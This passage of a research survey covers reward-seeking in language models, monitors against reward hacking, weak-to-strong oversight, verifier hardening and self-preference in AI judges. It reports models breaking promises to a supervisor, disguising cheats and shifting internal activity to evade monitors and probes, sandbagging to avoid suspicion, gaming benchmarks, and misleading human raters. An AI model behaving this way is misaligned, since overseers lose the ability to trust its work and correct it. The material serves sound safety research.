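
A generator might also learn to reason about what will earn reward and act accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of a reward. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking if it could fake its test results but doesn't because it decides a grader would probably catch it. It behaves as intended only while it expects cheating to be caught.

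It's hard to tell such a model from one that does what its developer wants, because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks that presented different claims as fact. One copy learned that the grader rewards a particular feature and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse.

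Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure:

grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate of the feature when the other authority prefers it.

A model that ignores the grader should have a gap near zero or below. Comparing two copies also helps cancel out a simpler effect, where a model uses a feature more just because it has read a lot about it.

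Højmark and colleagues applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. On neutral questions of coding style, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little.

The starkest result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

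| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it had read any of the documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to do so. The change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which nearly stopped it from breaking promises.

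Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark's team also trained three versions, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gap favoured the authority it was meant to flatter.

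The o3 results come from one training run, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The versions tested were unfinished, so the results don't show how o3 behaved after safety training. The documents described an automatic grader for checkable tasks, and a model may respond differently to its beliefs about an AI judge. The method also doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its values. The difference matters because collusion requires an aim beyond the score.

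A small replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and found no effect. It was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

Varied training may be one explanation for the difference. If a model trains on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in about 1% of the training, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, found that reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if training was varied enough.

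Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into a general framework. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests its predictions on several training pipelines. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

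Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a wider family of motives that training could favour equally, and that it's far from certain any of them will arise. A model that reliably tries to do what its developers intend can also score well across many tasks, provided the graders reward what the developers intended. Flaws in a judge therefore reward particular tricks and also give a model that studies its grader an advantage over one that just does the task.

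### Penalising exploitation during training

A developer who suspects exploitation can add a monitor that lowers the reward when it detects any, but the generator can learn to exploit the monitor too.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In their main task, the model wrote programs and could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. One monitor was a much larger Qwen3 model that read each program, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activity. Most runs still ended in cheating when either monitor was used to apply simple penalties.

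The generator learned to make its cheating look innocent. The share of cheating programs with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the larger model as monitor, and the share that printed neatly labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. With the probe as monitor, the generator first exploited mistakes the probe already made. Later, the generator's internal activity shifted so that the probe stopped detecting the cheating.

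Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes, so the generator had no pattern to learn. Even a simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was 70% or higher. This supports Gupta and Joshi's view that exploitable errors matter more than the initial error rate.

A little evasion is enough to make cheating more rewarding than honest attempts. An undetected cheat earned 3.5 points and a detected one 0.5, so cheats averaged 0.8 points when the monitor caught 90% of them. Honest attempts averaged about 1.25, since the model solved about 35% of the problems. If honest attempts kept earning that much, cheating would earn more again once the monitor caught fewer than 75% of cheats.

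Switching monitors may not help much either. In three runs where the large Qwen3 monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, three judges from other developers lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same programs, although the generator had never trained against them. Like the failed ensemble in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, this suggests that language models from different families share some weaknesses. More capable judges held up better during training, though.

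Light penalties didn't stop the cheating. Heavier ones suppressed it more often, but they could make avoiding the monitor more important than solving the problem. In the most extreme set-up with a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Dropping suspicious programs from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift in internal activity, though some runs still learned to cheat.

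Cheating emerged in fewer runs when the problems were easier, as one would expect from the reward formula. Without a monitor, the generator learned to cheat in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest. It could already solve about half of the easy problems, so honest solutions earned more reward from the start.

Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, more sensitive thresholds and a stronger judge in two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions that suggested a diagnosis. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned half as much credit as a correct answer, yet the model learned to agree too often. The improved monitor reduced this excess agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. In the other task, the model padded biographies with false facts. A simple judge penalty had no effect, but the improved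 one stopped the padding.

These results are encouraging, but Wong and colleagues knew what kind of exploitation to look for, and their generator did not write a separate chain of reasoning. They conclude that no method in any of their experiments fully removed exploitation without reducing performance to some extent.

Penalising bad behaviour may also fail if the model is reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that the penalty may change only the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, leaving its tendency to follow the grader intact. They cite earlier research in which training against misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. Anthropic's documentation describes a model that gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if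 anyone checks".

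## When a weaker judge can oversee a stronger generator

A judge can be less capable than its generator and still reward the right answers. Developers may have to rely on such judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect them to use each generation of AI systems to grade the training of the next, which would often make the judge the weaker model. People checking the work of very capable systems will also be weaker judges. A weaker judge is most likely to succeed when checking an answer is easier than producing it, its mistakes are random, it has good evidence, and someone can supply at least a few answers known to be correct.

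### Checking without being able to produce

Finding the two prime factors of 3,233 takes a search, but checking that 53 × 61 = 3,233 takes one multiplication. A judge that could not find the factors can still reject every wrong pair. Other tasks have no such shortcut. To check a solution to a word problem, a judge that doesn't have the answer more or less has to solve the problem itself, and finding a deliberately hidden fault in a program may be harder than hiding it.

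*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how this balance changes as models become more capable, using four games that language models play as an overseer, the Guard, and an opponent, the Houdini. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge, the Guard, picks one. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious fault in a program and the Guard looks for it. In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it.

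Engels and colleagues scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Writing G for the Guard's rating and H for the Houdini's,

chance that the Guard wins = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard has a 50% chance of beating an opponent with an equal rating and about a 9% chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. Each model also has a general rating, based on how people rank its answers in ordinary use. In the paper's model of oversight, a player's rating in a game stays flat until the player is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again when further ability no longer helps. The slopes of the Guard's and Houdini's lines determine how much a capability gap affects the outcome.

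Those slopes differed a lot between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly any better as Houdinis. In Mafia, both roles improved with ability, but Guards improved faster. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because ability helped Houdinis more than Guards. More capable Houdinis produced working backdoors more often, though they weren't better at hiding them.

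A developer might also oversee a much stronger model in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, that both improve at the same rate, and that the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. Overseeing it in one step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each step succeeds 50% of the time and both succeed 25% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. Dividing the gap into five steps slightly lowers the overall success rate, because every step is another chance to fail. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal capability, a single step is best.

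With the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest rate, but a judge that picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. None of these rates would be acceptable for a system that could do serious damage, and all of them fall as the gap between judge and generator widens.

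The games differ greatly from training, though. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and a model that role-plays an escape may not be able to carry one out. The Houdinis were also only prompted, never trained against a particular Guard, so the estimates don't account for a generator learning to exploit its judge.

### Judge quality and the capability gap

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether the capability gap between generator and judge also drives judge hacking during training. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind hold that it does, writing in their paper on debate training that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (quoted in Wang). The alternative is that the judge's own quality matters most, however capable the generator is.

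Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution, without the correct answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The reward was based on how strongly the judge preferred "Yes" to "No". The judges stayed frozen, and Wang ran 12 pairings of judge and generator, each two to four times.

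Before training, Wang set an acceptance threshold for each pairing so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers. The main measure is the fooled fraction h, which compares the judge's false-positive rate during training, FPR, with its rate at the start, FPR₀:

h = (FPR − FPR₀)/(1 − FPR₀).

A value of 0 means that the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than it did at the start, and 1 means that it accepts all of them. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge began by accepting 26.8% of the small generator's wrong answers. Between steps 101 and 150 it accepted 89%. That gives (0.89 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.268), or 0.85, so the false-positive rate had risen 85% of the way from its starting value to 100%.

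The table gives the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter generator. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | AUC at the start | False-positive rate, start → late | Fooled fraction | Generator's accuracy at step 150 (33% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 33% |
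| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 9% |

The accepted wrong answers were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The generator correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the best in the study, accepted it. In a sample of 220 accepted answers marked as wrong, 127 had errors in setting up the problem, 54 in the arithmetic and 28 in reading the question. The accepted wrong answers also weren't unusually long, so a developer looking for padding or stock phrases would have missed them.

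None of the 12 pairings raised average held-out accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage of training. To test whether the generators could have learned more from this amount of training, Wang repeated the runs with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger generator then improved by 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges' rewards had held it back. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from noise, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. Its collapse to 2% under the weakest OLMo judge is harder to explain without that judge's influence.

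Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang checked four of those pairings and found that the generator was mostly giving its most likely answer more consistently rather than improving. The same thing happened early in training when the reward was based on correct answers.

Judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation with the judge's lead over the generator was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. Wang also compared two pairings chosen in advance. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the small generator than the 7-billion-parameter one had over the larger generator, but its fooled fraction reached one half 3.5 times sooner. If the lead were what mattered, it should have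 taken at least as long.

This counts against the simplest version of the gap view, but 12 pairings are too few to formally separate judge quality from the gap, since the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. All four judges that graded both generators also had a lower AUC on the larger one's answers, so AUC as a measure of judge quality already includes some of the effect of a more capable generator.

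Most of the judges were also at least as large as their generators, while Kenton and colleagues' claim is about weaker judges. Wang's only smaller judge, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, solved 58.5% of the problems, about as many as the generator it graded. Its fooled fraction reached 0.98, but a larger judge of similar quality reached about the same fraction, and the smaller judge was fooled no sooner. Kenton and colleagues did use a weaker judge, and found that weakening it further sped up the exploitation. But weakening the judge while keeping the generator fixed both lowers the judge's quality and widens the gap between them, so that result fits both views. Telling the two views apart would require testing the same judge with several weaker generators and several stronger ones.

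A judge's AUC on the generator's own answers seems a better guide for choosing a judge than its size, because the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. AUC still leaves a lot unexplained, since two judges with AUCs of about 0.84 had fooled fractions of 0.67 and 0.82. Wang used one task and one prompt, had the judges answer without written reasoning, and applied no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Judges that solve the problem before grading might do much better.

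### Learning past a weaker teacher's mistakes

A generator trained on a weaker model's verdicts doesn't have to end up as weak as that model. If the weaker model's mistakes are random, as with Wong and colleagues' simulated monitors, the generator has no false pattern to learn from them. But it can learn a consistent bias, such as a preference for a confident tone.

Researchers at OpenAI ran the best-known test of how far a model can outdo its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is

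performance gap recovered = (student − weak model)/(ceiling − weak model).

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that just copied the weak model would recover none of it.

When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Burns and colleagues argue that a large model has already learned most of what the task requires during pretraining, so the weaker model's labels only need to indicate which task to do. For example, a model that can already tell true statements from false ones needs little more than to be shown that the labels are about truth.

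But the students also learned some of their weak teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. When a student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. In a test with artificial mistakes, students did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate.

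Burns and colleagues partly prevented the copying by adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. On language tasks, this raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest gap between supervisor and student. On chess puzzles, training a series of intermediate models helped.

Neither success carried over to the task closest to AI feedback, which was training a reward model for ChatGPT to predict which of two answers people preferred. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Intermediate models didn't help. The experiment measured only the reward model's accuracy, and no generator was trained against it.

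Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The large models were trained on a great deal of human-level text, so they were already familiar with the right answers, and knowledge beyond any human's may be harder to draw out. Future models will also be very good at predicting people, so they could copy a human rater's mistakes more easily than the large models here copied a small model's.

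Later work has mostly made these conditions more precise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on the student's error and identifies the weak model and the training objective as the main sources of limitation. The weak model has to generalise well and be calibrated (its confidence must match how often it is right), and training has to stop before the student fits the weak labels too closely. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the method to reward models and tests them on preferences that differ from those in training, where gains on familiar data may not carry over.

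Reinforcement learning depends on the student's starting point too. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared training with few problems, with noisy rewards and with rewards calculated without correct answers. Models did well when their written reasoning supported their answers before training. Others quickly reached the maximum reward by memorising answers that their reasoning didn't support. Fine-tuning those models on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning restored the benefit, which longer reinforcement learning was unlikely to do.

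In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, two researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods for a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The 97% was measured on one chat dataset, and Anthropic reported that the agents gamed the measure in ways it hadn't anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared in production.

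If developers know about a systematic bias, they can try to subtract it. This works only if the feature the judge favours isn't a real sign of quality. On one set of machine-written summaries, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that length correlated with human scores at 0.79, so correcting the judge for length made it worse at picking the best summaries. On a set of chat answers, the correction lowered the share of the top two answers that the judge found from 58% to 52%. The correction helped on a third dataset, where length was misleading. Developers need some trustworthy labels to know which case applies, and such labels are scarce when the judge is weaker than the generator.

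### People as the weaker evaluator

Human raters can be the weaker party, particularly when they have little time or can't see the material an answer relies on. Wen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks, which were answering questions about a long story and writing programs. Nobody had told the models to deceive. If the result holds in general, a more capable generator would learn to produce persuasive errors just by training on the approval of people who can't catch them.

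Other researchers who hoped to build on the experiment later examined its code and concluded that much of the effect could have come from the set-up. In the story task, the reward model received the question, the possible answers and the generator's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The generator received only the opening of each story, which in roughly 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. Because it could not be reliably right, it could raise its reward only by being persuasive. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

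The critics re-ran one version of the story task with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave both the generator and the reward model the whole story and had the generator reason before answering. The exploitation disappeared, and accuracy rose above 70%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The model therefore needed the full story to learn the task, but changing the model or prompts was enough to stop the exploitation.

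Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story deliberately, because real raters often can't read a long document to check every answer, and earlier research on weak evaluators had also hidden the text from judges. They also pointed out that they had never directly rewarded deceiving people. This is a fair defence of the scenario, since it is common for raters not to open a cited report. It is a weaker defence of calling the pipeline standard, because a developer would normally give the generator the text it was answering questions about.

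The critics re-ran only one version of one task and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their re-run casts doubt on the size of the effect and on whether it appears under ordinary conditions. It is also relevant to weak evaluators generally. The reward model in the original experiment failed largely because it lacked a document, and supplying that document is much easier than making an evaluator more intelligent. Where no such document exists, a developer can try other help, such as a critic that argues against the generator's answer.

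### How many human labels a judge can save

Giving a judge the correct answers can make up for its weakness. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, including them in 10% of the judge's prompts kept training stable. But outside school maths, correct answers usually come from experts, who are slow and expensive. One compromise is to have the judge grade everything and experts grade a small sample, then use the experts' grades to correct the judge.

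Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model is right. The standard correction is

estimated accuracy = judge's acceptance rate + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on the sample.

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers. On a separate sample of 500, it accepts 71% while experts accept 63%. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 70% gives an estimate that experts would accept 62% of the 10,000 answers. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, but with a good judge the developer needs fewer expert labels to reach the same precision.

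Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many fewer. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. No unbiased method can reduce the number of expert labels by more than a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²).

"Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier" (Dorner et al., 2024) proves that if a judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model it is judging, the judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. Under those conditions, ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels, can't exceed 0.5. A developer who would have needed 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, even if the judge grades a billion answers.

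In practice the saving is often smaller. If a model is right 80% of the time, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, then ρ² is about 0.26, the factor is 1.36, and the developer still needs about 735 of the original 1,000 labels.

A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't guarantee a saving. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer will agree with experts 95% of the time. A weak judge can also rank a worse model above a better one. On a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, a judge might get 80 right, while model A gets those 80 plus 5 more and model B gets those 80 plus 10 more. Graded against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake.

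The theorem assumes that every answer and every verdict is either right or wrong. It also assumes that the developer draws the expert-graded sample at random, requires an unbiased estimate, and uses no information about which questions are likely to cause trouble. The judge's agreement and the model's accuracy are comparable as measures of ability only when judging is about as hard as doing the task.

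Relaxing these assumptions helps somewhat. If the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict, the limit of 2 still holds for the standard correction, under a matching condition on the judge's accuracy. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for that correction rises to 4. Dorner and colleagues also point to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, and to evaluators trained for one job. Choosing the expert sample more carefully might also help a little.

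Savings in the experiments mostly stayed under the twofold limit. On a multiple-choice knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark, judges that gave a plain verdict saved less than half the labels, except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Even GPT-4 saved less than half when it judged a somewhat weaker model.

The limit applies to measuring a model's average accuracy. It doesn't directly apply to training, where a biased reward can still be useful, but it does affect anyone who wants to audit that training. To find out whether a generator has improved or has learned to exploit its judge, a developer needs an estimate that doesn't depend on trusting the judge. If the generator has surpassed the judge, that estimate costs at least half as much as having experts do the whole evaluation. The same limit applies to crowdworkers when their majority verdict is less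 accurate than the model.

### Weak models repairing the checks

A weaker model can also contribute by improving the automatic checks that do the grading. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, often earn their rewards from such checks, in the form of programs that run tests or inspect files. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 of these tasks and found that agents could cheat on 22% of them. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the figure was 53%.

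Their remedy begins by moving the check into a separate workspace and copying over only the files it needs, so an agent can't edit the tests that grade it. One copy of a model then tries to earn full marks without doing the task. Whenever it succeeds, another copy repairs the check, and the first attacks the repaired version. A repair counts only if a reviewer confirms that it hasn't changed the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a model that hasn't seen the check succeeds in a fresh attempt.

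In one case, an agent had to fix a bug in the astronomy software Astropy. Moving the check wasn't enough, because the agent's whole working folder moved with it, including tests the agent had written to replace the real ones. The first remedy was to transfer only the file containing the bug fix.

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna to repair 102 Terminal Bench tasks, then had three stronger models attack them. The figures are shares of attempts before and after the repairs.

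| Stronger model | Successful attacks, no access to the check's code | Successful attacks after reading the code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Unlike an ordinary judge, the weaker model could read the check's code while attacking it, try again after each failure, and confirm an exploit by running it. Repeated rounds of attack and repair also worked better than collecting attacks first and repairing once. When Claude Opus 5 could read the code, 63.1% of its attacks succeeded after the repeated process, compared with 72.5% after the better of two one-off repairs. That one-off repair also blocked honest solutions more often.

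Still, an attacker that can read the code gets through about half the time. This matters for training because a generator can learn a good deal about a check from thousands of rewards without reading it. Zeng and colleagues tested attacks they had prompted for, so it is unknown how well the repaired checks would work throughout a long training run. They also relied on GPT-5.6-Sol to confirm which attacks counted as cheating, including its own attacks. The tasks they chose had verified solutions, and the weaker model could already solve them. On tasks the weaker model can't solve, it would be harder to tell whether a repair had blocked a cheat or an unexpected correct solution.

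## Whether AI judges prefer their own answers

Even a capable judge with good evidence may rate its own answers higher than they deserve. Early studies of this self-preference found that models tended to pick their own answers in direct comparisons, but such win rates don't separate bias from deserved wins. Better-controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find a smaller bias that varies widely between judges, and some judges rate their own answers too low.

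### What a win rate leaves out

Suppose judges A and B each compare their own answers with a rival's on 100 maths problems, and exactly one of the two answers to each problem is right. Each judge picks its own answer 70 times.

Judge A had the right answer to 70 of its 100 problems. It picks its own answer on 63 of those, and on 7 of the 30 that the rival got right. Judge B had the right answer to only 50 of its 100. It picks its own answer on 48 of those, and on 22 of the 50 that the rival got right. Both have a win rate of 70%, which matches the share of problems A got right but is 20 points higher than the share B got right. When the rival is right, A wrongly picks its own answer 23% of the time, and B 44%.

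Even B's 44% may reflect poor problem-solving rather than favouritism. B got these problems wrong, and a judge that can't solve a problem will often pick a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. To check, a researcher can replace B's wrong answers with a third model's wrong answers to the same problems. If B picks those over the rival's right answers on 20 of the 50 problems, or 40%, self-preference could explain only the remaining 4 percentage points.

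Medical advice and poems rarely have an answer key, so researchers compare a judge's rankings with those of outside judges. Suppose eight judges each rank the same eight answers, one written by each judge. One judge ranks its own answer sixth, while the others rank it seventh on average. In its own ranking, its answer beats two of seven rivals, a win rate of 29%, but the judge still favours itself by one place. If every judge, including the one that wrote it, ranks an answer first, that judge has a win rate of 100% and no measured bias. Outside judges can also be wrong, so this method shows only that a judge disagrees with the others about its own work.

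### Bias measured against known answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on problems in maths, general knowledge and programming. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders, and an answer key or program tests determined which answers were correct. Judges that did better on the tasks also picked their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5 72B picked its own maths answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 97% of the time.

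Qwen2.5 72B still picked its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time in general knowledge when it was wrong and the other model was right. In such cases, stronger models picked their own answers more often than weaker ones did on both tasks. The 97% and the 86% are consistent because Qwen2.5 72B was rarely wrong when the other model was right.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that much of this bias came from hard problems rather than from who wrote the answer. They repeated four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', and added the substitution test from the example above. For every problem where a judge's answer was wrong or worse, they replaced it with another model's wrong or worse answer and asked the judge again. The bias was still statistically significant in 51% of cases, but on average only about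 10% of the originally measured bias remained.

| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54% | +20 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 33% | −5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 30% | +1 point |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended requests | 44% | +23 points |

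The 10% is an average that includes cases where the excess turned negative, so it hides cases where much more of the bias remained. More than a third of Qwen2.5 72B's measured bias in maths remained, although that figure comes from only 20 problems. Roytburg and colleagues also tried using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar but noisier, so the judge's belief in a false conclusion probably doesn't fully explain the remaining bias. The control may be a little too strict, because if a judge also favours related models and one of them supplied the substitute, the subtraction removes that favour as well.

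### Bias measured without an answer key

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of about equally good answers to open-ended questions. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two outside models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both advised cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it.

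Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure is

self-preference = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders − share of outside pairs where it picks a designated answer in both orders.

Outside pairs contain answers from two models other than the judge, one of which the researchers designate in advance. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of the pairs that included it and the designated answer in 43.4% of outside pairs, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 19.3% and 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias.

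A judge's capability didn't predict its bias well. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a judge's bias and the quality of its own answers. They also tested how often each judge picked the better of two answers that differed greatly in quality. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 both picked the better answer 82% of the time, but one had a self-preference of 2 points and the other had 23. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge is fair because it is strong, or because an earlier version was fair. Three of the 17 judges with a clear bias scored close to chance on this test, so their preferences may mean little.

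Yang and colleagues say that subtracting the second share removes the effect of a judge's general taste in style. I doubt it does.

The formula counts every outside pair in both directions, so the second share reflects how decisive a judge is and how little answer order affects it, but not which style it prefers. A judge that prefers bullet points and writes in them would still appear to favour its own answers.

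*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used the ranking method on 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

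| Judge | Win rate of its own answers | Average place from itself | Average place from the others | Self-preference, in places, adjusted for order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

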